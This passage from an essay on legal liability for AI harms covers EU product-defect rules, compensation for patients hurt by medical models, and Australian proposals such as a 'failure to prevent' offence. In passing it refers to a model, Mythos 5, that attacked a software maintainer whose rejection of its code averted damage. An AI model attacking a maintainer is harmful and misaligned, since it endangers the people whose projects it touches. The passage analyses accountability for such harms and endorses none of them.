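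Compensating an injured patient doesn't require judging the model's disposition, because the only question is whether the patient or the company should bear the cost. The hospital bill is the same whether the model was reckless or had a single unlucky failure. It would also be unreasonable to ask the patient for the kind of evidence the institute collected about Mythos 5, which took months of work and private access to the model's reasoning. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

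Suppose a medical model gives a dangerous answer once in ten million uses, and each such answer causes €50,000 of damage. The company could cover the cost by adding half a cent to the price of each use. Paying for the damage would not imply that the model was bad, and the model might well be safer than any doctor.

Courts do consider tendencies when they decide whether a product is "defective". A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect fewer than one dangerous answer in ten million. The injured patient would then get nothing under the directive. But the court would be judging how safe the product was, which is a narrower question than what the model is disposed to do in every situation that might lead it to behave badly.

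The maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked is in the reverse position. The model's disposition was much worse, but the maintainer rejected the code, so there may be no damage to compensate. If liability for harm were companies' only reason to fix their models, they would have had little reason to fix this one until an attack succeeded.

Australia's proposals would partly fill that gap. The planned regulator could penalise companies that breach safety obligations or fail to report incidents quickly, without waiting for serious damage. The review that followed the Medicare breach also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age, a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prosecution would have to prove the company's lack of care, but would not have to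 prove anything about the model's intentions.
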